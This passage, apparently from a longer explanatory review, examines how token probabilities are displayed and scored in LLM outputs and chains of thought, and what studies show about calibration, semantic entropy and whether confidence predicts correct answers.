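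Control over sampling may also play a part. OpenAI groups logprobs with temperature and top-p in its instructions on what to remove, and Google now recommends leaving sampling settings to the model. If logprobs were calculated after these settings were applied, they could reveal a company's chosen settings. One user on OpenAI's forum suggested that the company calculated its published logprobs separately to conceal some tokens. Another, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, called the values "flaky". Neither provided evidence of OpenAI's motives.

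Token probabilities may sometimes be missing just because a company hasn't built the feature for a particular model or interface. DeepSeek's older restriction is hard to explain as secrecy, since the company returned the full chain of thought, expressly allowed users to train other models on it, and had released R1's weights. OpenAI's Responses API also lacked logprobs at first, and OpenAI added them later.

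### Where the evidence comes from

For most leading closed models, then, developers can't see token probabilities in reasoning mode. A tool that displays confidence for such a model must use something else, such as a confidence score the model wrote when prompted for one, or probabilities that another model assigned to the text.

Repeated sampling can recover a little of the missing information. If a closed model gives the same answer in 45 of 50 runs, the probability of that answer is about 0.90, with a standard error of 0.04. This estimate averages over many different hidden chains of reasoning, so it can't show which tokens were uncertain in any one chain, or whether the answer was already fixed when the chain began.

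Published research on token probabilities within long chains of thought therefore relies mostly on open-weight models. Other researchers can download the weights and repeat the measurements. But closed models may differ in size and training, and outsiders can't run the same measurements on them to check whether the findings carry over.

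## How do displays turn token probabilities into colours and step scores?

Most displays colour the background of each token according to its probability, and some also combine the probabilities into one score per step. The designer has to decide which number to show and where to set the cutoffs between colours, and these decisions affect which parts of a text look doubtful.

### Colours for detecting machine-written text

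*GLTR* (2019), by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, introduced an early display of this kind to help people recognise text written by a language model. At each position in the text, a small detection model, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, ranks all the words it might have written by probability. GLTR colours the word that actually appears green if it is in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Generated text came out mostly green and yellow, because sampling software favoured likely words, while human writing contained more red and purple.

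Colouring by rank can give a different impression from colouring by probability. In the pens log, "First" was the third most likely way to begin step 2, so GLTR would colour it green, but its probability was only 0.06.

To test the display, Gehrmann and colleagues asked 35 students to pick out the human-written texts from five shown without colours, then from five shown with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, the colours suited the task well because they measured how closely the words matched what a model would write. Later tools use similar colours for a different purpose, to help readers judge whether a text is reliable.

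### LLMbench

*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a browser tool for scholars who want to read the outputs of two models closely, side by side. Tokens with a probability above about 70% have no colour. Below that, the background goes from pale yellow through orange to deep red as the probability falls. Clicking on a token opens a panel with its probability, the main alternatives and the entropy at that position. Simpler tools, such as the one in Transformer Lab's *visualize logprobs*, show a token's percentage when the user hovers over it.

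To help readers navigate long responses, LLMbench can plot entropy as a curve over the whole response or show each token as a small coloured cell in a grid. It also has buttons that jump to "Forks", where the chosen token had a probability below 70%, and to "Uncertain" positions, where entropy was highest. In Berry's example, a comparison of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, the tool counted 174 forks and 399 uncertain positions. The Gemini response was 399 tokens long, so "Uncertain" may rank every position in it rather than select the unusual ones.

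The 26th token of that response was "concerning", with a probability of 11.76%. The alternatives were "the" (15.11%), "through" (13.91%), "in" (12.80%) and "themes" (11.76%). According to Berry, "through" would have left the meaning much the same, whereas "the" would have taken the sentence in a different direction. The colour doesn't show this difference. Berry acknowledges that high entropy may reflect a real fork in the argument, a habitual hedge or an arbitrary choice between near-synonyms, and leaves the interpretation to the reader.

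The panel gives the entropy at this position as 2.315 bits. Rescaling the five listed probabilities to sum to 1 produces exactly this figure, which suggests that LLMbench leaves out the remaining 34.7%. With five candidates, entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits, so the reading is almost at its ceiling. Counting the missing probability as one extra token gives 2.44 bits, and the true value is probably higher still. Because of this ceiling, the curve flattens out at the most uncertain positions.

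### LLM-FACETS and the claim about guessing

In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) present a tool for people who audit language models, including compliance officers who don't program. It colours each token by its probability: dark green for at least 0.8, light green from 0.6, yellow from 0.4, orange from 0.2 and red below 0.2. They write that the colours let auditors who don't understand log probabilities immediately identify when a model is "guessing".

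We can check this claim by applying the thresholds to tokens whose circumstances we know. The table uses the coin flips from Toney-Wails and Wails, the football example from Wen and colleagues, the invented pens log and Berry's example.

| Token | Probability | LLMbench | LLM-FACETS | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | almost 1 | No colour | Dark green | The model named the result of a coin flip |
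| "left" | 0.773 | No colour | Light green | The model got the player's position wrong |
| "Split" | 0.46 | Coloured | Yellow | The model chose between methods with the same answer |
| "At" | 0.252 | Coloured | Orange | The model chose between harmless wordings |
| "concerning" | 0.118 | Coloured | Red | The model chose how to continue a sentence |

The token that best fits the ordinary meaning of "guess" is dark green, and the factual error is light green. The warm colours all appear on choices of method or wording. These examples show that a reader can't tell from the colour alone whether a model is guessing, though they don't show how often each case occurs.

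Low probability sometimes accompanies doubt. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) divides the most frequent low-probability tokens in reasoning text into two groups. Words such as "misunderstood" reflect genuine uncertainty, while largely interchangeable openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" reflect a choice among several valid continuations. Errors can also appear in the same colour as correct text. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a small model had to correct machine translations. The words it wrongly left unchanged had an average probability of 0.95, the same as those it rightly left unchanged, so LLM-FACETS would typically colour both dark green.

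Lucas and colleagues warn that a low-probability token in GPT-4o doesn't mean the same thing as one in a smaller open-weight model, which makes fixed thresholds hard to justify across models. They also say they have not tested the tool in a formal user study.

Other tools come with similar claims about thinking. Columbia University's *TokenProbe* is described as showing how models "think in real-time", and Schultheis and John offer *Llama-Annotate* partly as a way to gain intuition about a model's "thinking". Both display only the probabilities of the chosen tokens and their alternatives.

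Displays also differ in which colours they use for high and low probabilities. In UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Visualizing LLMs response uncertainty* (2024), darker red means a higher probability, while in LLMbench and LLM-FACETS red means a lower one. A display therefore needs a legend, which should also show whether the software logged raw or processed values.

### Four ways to score a step

A tool that scores whole steps has to combine many probabilities into one number. For a step of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, four common choices are

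$$\text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad \text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n} \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i p_i$$

The product is the probability that the model would write exactly this step, given the text before it. It shrinks as steps get longer, so it is a poor way to compare steps of different lengths. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the $n$-th root, and equals $e$ raised to the mean logprob. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) prefers it to the arithmetic mean, which is more sensitive to high probabilities and so more likely to overstate confidence. *Functional Entropy* (2026) justifies using the minimum on the grounds that a single low-confidence token may be enough to make a text unreliable.

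The four scores can differ enormously for the same step:

| Step | Product | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 99 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 9 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 of the pens log ("Split…") | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Step 4 of the pens log ("6 × 4 = 24") | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

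In the second row, the model gave 90% of its probability to other tokens at one position, so the text could easily have continued differently there. Yet the geometric mean falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. A step in which every token had a probability of 0.97 would get almost the same score, although it has no such position.

The effect depends on length. If one token has probability $q$ and all the others have probability $p$, the geometric mean is

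$$p\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{1/n}$$

As $n$ grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the unusual token's effect on the score shrinks toward zero. The token at 0.10 lowers the score of a 10-token step to 0.79, but that of a 1,000-token chain only to 0.988. For the same reason, a tool that treats sentences as steps may flag a token that a tool scoring whole paragraphs averages away.

If a display applied the LLM-FACETS colours to step scores, either mean would make all five steps of the pens log dark green, including the one where the model chose its method. The minimum would make step 2 yellow and leave the others dark green.

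The minimum has the opposite weakness, since one harmless word choice can determine a whole step's score. It also tends to fall as steps get longer. If each token independently had a 1% chance of having a probability below 0.2, about 10% of 10-token steps would contain at least one such token, compared with 63% of 100-token steps.

Several scores fall between the mean and the minimum. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages the few highest token entropies in a program, so that one odd token doesn't decide the score alone. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) averages the confidence of each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest result. In the 100-token example, that score would be 0.545 if each token is a word. *Oops, Wait* (2026) uses the least confident 10% of token groups in a chain of thought. Whether any of these scores tracks correctness has to be tested empirically.

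Correcting for length can also give words with more tokens too high a score. Suppose one word is a single token with a probability of 0.60, and another consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99. The first word is more likely (0.60 against 0.495), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.70 against 0.60). *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports this problem in a grammar test, where two-token singular verbs always had a higher mean logprob than their one-token plural forms after the early stages of training.

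None of these formulas accounts for what depends on a token. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes ordering steps for inspection by their uncertainty multiplied by the importance of the conclusions that rest on them. Under that rule, "Split" would get a low priority if the tool detected that both methods lead to 24. But the tool has to infer which conclusions depend on which steps, and may get this wrong. The proposal also calls for an interface to explain why it highlighted a passage, since token probabilities and disagreement between samples measure different things.

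### Do highlights help programmers?

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting with 30 programmers at a large US technology company. Each programmer had up to 10 minutes for each of three Python tasks, and started each task from a flawed solution written by OpenAI's Codex model. One solution had no highlights, one had tokens highlighted if their generation probability was below 0.694, and one had tokens highlighted if programmers were likely to edit them. The researchers randomised the task order and the type of highlighting for each task.

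For the predicted edits, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, six per task, and highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. They then chose the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters in total.

| Average result | No highlights | Low generation probability | Predicted edits |
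|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

In a study of 30 programmers, highlighting code by generation probability had no measurable benefit over no highlighting. Programmers finished significantly faster when the highlights marked predicted edits instead, and they found those highlights more useful. The number of unit tests passed did not differ significantly between conditions, though a study this small could miss modest effects.

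Two examples suggest why the probabilities didn't help. In a task on converting numbers to base 7, the solution added an unwanted "0" to every result. Highlighting based on predicted edits marked only that character. Highlighting based on generation probabilities marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several ways. In another task, it left a wrong function name unmarked.

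Programmers also responded differently to the two kinds of highlight, so they evidently didn't edit a token just because it was highlighted. Of the tokens with low generation probabilities, they left 73.9% unchanged when highlighted and 76.8% when not. For tokens predicted to be edited, highlighting reduced the share left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%.

This was a best case for predicted edits, because the predictions came from people who had corrected the same code. A general tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) works towards this by collecting faulty programs with minimal repairs and using them to estimate which lines and tokens need changing. *HiLDe* (2025) still highlights uncertain tokens, but also takes into account whether the alternatives would change the program's meaning. If a programmer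 picks an alternative, the tool rewrites the code that follows.

In interviews, most programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues said they disliked exact percentages, and many preferred shading. They also found a single score for the whole program too vague to locate errors. Several assumed that unhighlighted code was correct, which is risky because highlights can't mark missing code. The base 7 solution also failed to handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the predicted edits for that task submitted code with this fault, though programmers in the other conditions did so at similar rates.

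### Do highlights help people check answers?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied readers of ordinary prose. They recruited 192 people in the US, mostly graduates and none with a medical occupation, and gave each eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

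The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed no uncertainty information. The second shaded words red according to their token probabilities. The third split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth gave one score for the whole answer. The researchers got the scores in the last two by asking the model how uncertain it was, so the study didn't test step scores computed from token probabilities.

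For the shaded words, the software averaged the logprobs of each word's tokens, converted the average to a probability and subtracted it from 1. This understates uncertainty for words that take several tokens. The earlier example, "photosynthesis", would get an uncertainty of 0.16, but the probability of the whole word implies 0.41.

Participants who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information, but they were no more accurate (64.8% compared with 65.7%). Agreement was higher by similar amounts when the AI was right (88.6% compared with 82.7%) and when it was wrong (57.3% compared with 51.7%). Because the AI's answers were right and wrong equally often, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

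With the display of separate arguments, agreement stayed about the same, but people checked less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the display as a substitute for outside checks. Step scores on a chain of thought might likewise make readers check less, even if they are meant to encourage scrutiny, but neither this study nor the one with programmers tested long chains of thought.

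### Showing many outputs instead of one

Coloured text shows where the model might have continued differently, but not what it would have written from there. A tool can find that out by sampling responses to the same prompt repeatedly. One mode of LLMbench runs a prompt 3 to 20 times and measures how many words the responses share. In Berry's example, any two of five Gemini responses shared 42.4% of their words on average.

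*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, which merges many responses into one graph. It joins words that match or have similar meanings in context and draws each response as a path through them, so paths separate where responses differ and rejoin where they agree. For the pens problem, one branch would begin with "Split" and another with "One", and both would end at 24. A reader could see that the method didn't affect the answer. GROVE also works for models that don't return token probabilities.

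Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of the same responses in three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants. People were 12 percentage points better at judging which of two sets was more varied when they used the graph. With the list, they were about 6 points better at answering detailed questions about one set and 10 points better at finding specific differences between two sets. Most participants liked the idea of having both. GROVE works best for fairly short responses with similar structures, so a chain of thought with thousands of tokens would probably need condensing before its branches were readable.

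## Does high confidence mean that a step or an answer is correct?

A high token probability is some evidence that a short answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model and its training. The evidence is weaker for a step in a chain of thought, and harder to gather, because checking every step by hand takes a lot of work. Researchers therefore tend to compare step scores with the correctness of the final answer or with another model's grades.

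### Calibration and its limits

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compute it by sorting $N$ answers into bins by confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

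$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, so fuller bins count for more. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

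Scores can have a low ECE without helping to find errors. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and got 70% right would have an ECE of 0, but its scores would be the same for right and wrong answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model only to reduce its calibration error brought the ECE close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than random guessing.

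Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is more useful for finding errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the scores are random and 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If the model in the example used only the confidence values 0.95 and 0.65, its AUROC would be 0.62.

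### Why probability and correctness come apart

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text, whether or not the text is true. When one token is the whole answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, the token's probability is also the model's confidence in the answer. This doesn't hold for longer answers, which can be worded in several ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model for the capital of France. It might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, none would look very likely, even though the model would always name the same city.

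In a chain of thought, each probability also takes the earlier text as given. Suppose step 3 is right 80% of the time, and step 4 follows correctly from it 99% of the time. Unless errors cancel out, step 4's result is right only about 79% of the time, but the log may show 0.99 for it. Small risks add up in the same way, so if each of ten steps has a 97% chance of being right when all the earlier steps are right, the chain reaches the right answer about 74% of the time.

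Asking for a one-word verdict avoids the problem of wording, but the verdict can still be confidently wrong. In the example OpenAI uses to distinguish certainty from correctness, the wrong verdict, "True", had a probability of 99.59%. For another question that the Ada Lovelace article only partly covered, GPT-4o correctly answered "False" with a slightly lower probability, 99.14%. OpenAI advises developers to test verdicts and thresholds on their own task before relying on them.

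### Measuring uncertainty over meanings

Semantic entropy is an attempt to remove the effect of wording. Kuhn and colleagues defined it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which GPT-3.5 judged.
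3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over groups instead of over individual answers.

If $c$ is a group of answers $s$ to the question $x$, then

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

For the three replies about Paris, the entropy over wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0 because all three belong to one group. If half the probability went to replies that named Lyon, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit.

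Semantic entropy targets errors that change from one sample to the next. For example, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. In their tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for the probability of a "True" verdict.

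A simpler version ignores token probabilities and counts the answers in each group. It performed about as well, which suggests that most of the useful information came from disagreement between samples. It also works with closed models that return no logprobs.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. More fundamentally, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

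Later work has tried to fix weaknesses in semantic entropy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that a handful of samples may miss some meanings, and that sorting answers into separate groups ignores degrees of similarity. It combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from the same samples, because the two kinds of uncertainty reveal different failures. Errors that a model makes consistently and confidently are still hard to identify. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, includes semantic entropy among its detectors but uses a different model to judge whether answers share a meaning, so its scores may not match those from other versions.

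### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

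The reliability of a given probability also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct, compared with only 55% of the answers to which GPT-3.5 gave similar probabilities.

The damage from post-training shows up in newer models too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, running the post-trained versions in their usual chat format:

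| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated after post-training. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, which is what a model with that error rate would score if it gave a probability close to 1 to every answer it chose. On average, ECE rose by 0.158. Most of that increase (0.131) appeared even when the researchers ran the post-trained models without the chat format.

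When asked whether an answer was true, the models gave "True" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher on average if the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than if the same answer came from the user. A developer who wants a model to judge an answer may therefore do better to present it as the user's.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why base models start out calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch. Post-training that rewards preferred or successful responses doesn't correct it in the same way. They compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained only to imitate example responses were better calibrated than one that also went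 through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair.

Benchmarks may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know", and developers who train for high scores end up encouraging confident guesses.

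To test their theory on longer answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and those were typically overconfident.

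Writing a chain of thought also worsened calibration on mathematics. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a set of harder problems.

The theory predicts poor calibration here because good calibration requires a model to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do when the problem is hard and the chain is long. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by training small add-ons for several Qwen base models to predict that spread from the question alone. The better an add-on predicted the spread, the better calibrated the model's answers were.

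Developers can restore some of the calibration lost in preference training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the logits by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on questions with known answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, temperature scaling reduced a preference-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, and further training designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024. To apply either method to reasoning steps, developers would need steps that someone had already marked right or wrong.

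### Step confidence on 300 maths problems

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, compared step scores with final answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, wrote one chain of thought for each of 300 GSM8K problems at temperature 0.1. Zhao split the chains into steps, about five per chain, and scored each step by the mean logprob of its tokens.

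The geometric mean of the token probabilities in each first step ranged only from 0.906 to 1.000. LLM-FACETS would colour all of these steps dark green, but the model got just 63% of the problems right. The rank correlation between first-step confidence and a correct final answer was 0.166, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60, which means that a chain that ended in a right answer would have a more confident first step than one that ended in a wrong answer about 60% of the time. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but it is too weak to show which chains to trust.

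Zhao also reports that calibration got worse along the chain, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. These figures use a different confidence score, computed from the mean logprob $\bar{\ell}$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{\ell} + 1.5)}}$$

A logprob can't be above 0, so this score can't exceed 0.818. All 300 first steps scored between 0.802 and 0.818. Since confidence hardly varies, the ECE is roughly the difference between 0.81 and the share of problems the model got right. An ECE of 0.186 implies an accuracy of about 63%, and an ECE of 0.312 implies about 50%.

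Only chains with at least eight steps can contribute to the last figure, and those probably belong to harder problems. This change in the mix of problems can explain the rise in ECE, so the rise doesn't show that probabilities are less reliable at late steps than at early steps in the same chain.

The trend itself is also uncertain. Only 42 problems had an eighth step (25 in another of Zhao's tables). Zhao gives the trend's rank correlation as 0.27, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.45). That figure seems inconsistent with the paper's ECE values, which never fall from one step to the next and would give a correlation close to 1.

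A larger problem is that the same model got about 90% right when Zhao ran it on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, compared with 63% in the smaller run. The difference is far too large to be chance, so something in the set-up must have changed. At 90% accuracy, first-step confidences between 0.906 and 1.000 would be only slightly too high, so the severe overconfidence in the smaller run may not be typical even of this model. The study also has a single author and tests small models, mostly on school-level arithmetic.

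### Answers sampled after each step

Zhao got a stronger signal from a method that doesn't use the logged probabilities. From the end of each step, the model completed the solution five times at a temperature of 0.7, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers. Zhao then separated the chains in which this entropy never rose between steps, within a tiny tolerance, from those in which it rose at least once.

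| Model and problems | Chains with no rise | Accuracy with no rise | Accuracy with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all of GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

Chains with more rises in entropy were also less accurate. On MATH500, accuracy was 43.4% for chains with one rise, 24.2% for two and 9.7% for three or more. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness, partly because some chains converged quickly on a wrong answer.

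The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In three further runs of 300 problems with different random seeds, the accuracy gap was 5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original run. Longer chains have more chances for a rise, but a gap remained after Zhao adjusted for length.

Ordinary voting also did slightly better as a filter. Zhao sampled three complete chains per problem and kept the problems on which the chains agreed most. When each method kept 73.7% of the problems, accuracy was 70.6% with voting and 68.8% with sampling after each step. Voting used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with roughly 1,500 for the other method.

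A chain passes Zhao's test if the sampled answers gradually converge or if all five agree from the first step onwards. The test can therefore help predict whether an answer is right without showing whether the steps determined it.

### Agreement with a trained step-grader

The most favourable evidence for step scores comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*. They sampled 8,000 responses from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, with 16 for each question in MATH500. They split the responses into steps at blank lines and scored each step by its mean logprob. A second model, trained to grade steps in mathematical solutions, scored the same steps.

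To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used a measure called nDCG, which comes from research on search engines. If $g_i$ is the grade of the step that the confidence score ranks in place $i$, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

A good step counts more if it is near the top of the list, and a perfect order scores 1. The result was 0.9022, which Wang and colleagues describe as strong agreement.

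But nDCG can be high even for a useless ranking if most of the steps are good. If four of five steps have a grade of 1 and the other has a grade of 0, putting the bad step first, the worst possible order, still gives an nDCG of 0.76. Random orders average 0.92, which is higher than the reported result. The real grades may be spread differently, so this example doesn't show that the scores did no better than chance. Checking that would require the average nDCG of random orders on the same steps, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

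Even perfect agreement would show only that the scores match another model's grades. Those grades can be wrong, and they may be higher for the same fluent, conventional steps that get high probabilities.

A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that step scores contain useful information. During reinforcement learning, they used the scores to leave out of the model's updates the least confident steps in successful attempts and the most confident steps in failed attempts. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 54.5%, compared with 53.4% when they left out random steps. The difference is about one percentage point, and they tested only a single small model.

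### Fewer uncertain positions in wrong answers

In some settings, reasoning that ends in a wrong answer looks more confident than reasoning that ends in a right one. In *ThinkRouter*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. They recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each position and counted how many positions fell below various cutoffs. In most cases, reasoning that led to wrong answers had a smaller share of low-confidence positions than reasoning that led to right answers, especially for cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.9.

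However, Xu and colleagues used a method called Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a blend of the most likely tokens at each position, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. They suggest that blending incompatible options introduces noise, which may build up until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported answer. If so, the pattern might not appear in a normal chain of thought. Wrong answers also tended to follow longer reasoning, and repetition there could have raised the share of confident positions.

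Xu and colleagues used the finding to design ThinkRouter, which picks a single token when confidence is low and blends tokens otherwise. On three sets of science and maths questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 74.3% with Soft Thinking alone to 80.5%. Switching between the two modes at random reached 76.4%, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on confidence.

The results from Xu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different comparisons. Within one solution, a muddled step may well score lower than the steps around it. Across solutions to different problems, one in which the model made an early mistake and never rechecked it may show higher confidence than one in which the model kept comparing alternatives. A low-scoring step may therefore be worth checking, but a solution without one is not necessarily more likely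 to be correct.

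## Where in a chain of thought is the model uncertain?

A small share of the tokens in a chain of thought accounts for most of the model's uncertainty. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, at temperature 1, on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Of the more than one million tokens they measured, 50.64% had entropy below 0.01 and only 20% had entropy above 0.672.

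These figures are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An entropy below 0.01 means the most likely token had a probability above 99.8%, and 0.672 is roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. A colour display would therefore show more than half of this text as near-certain, even though AIME problems are hard.

Other measurements also show that entropy is concentrated in a minority of tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the top 0.5% of tokens had an entropy of at least about 1.55 in one large collection of maths solutions and 1.60 in another. The average entropy of a chain therefore depends mostly on how many uncertain tokens it contains.

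Those positions also tend to sit close together, according to *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026). Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain that entropy often stays high for several tokens after an important choice, while the model works out what follows from it. To find where a choice begins, they look for a jump in entropy from one token to the next:

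$$\Delta_t = \max(0,\; H_t - H_{t-1})$$

### Connectives, digits and symbols

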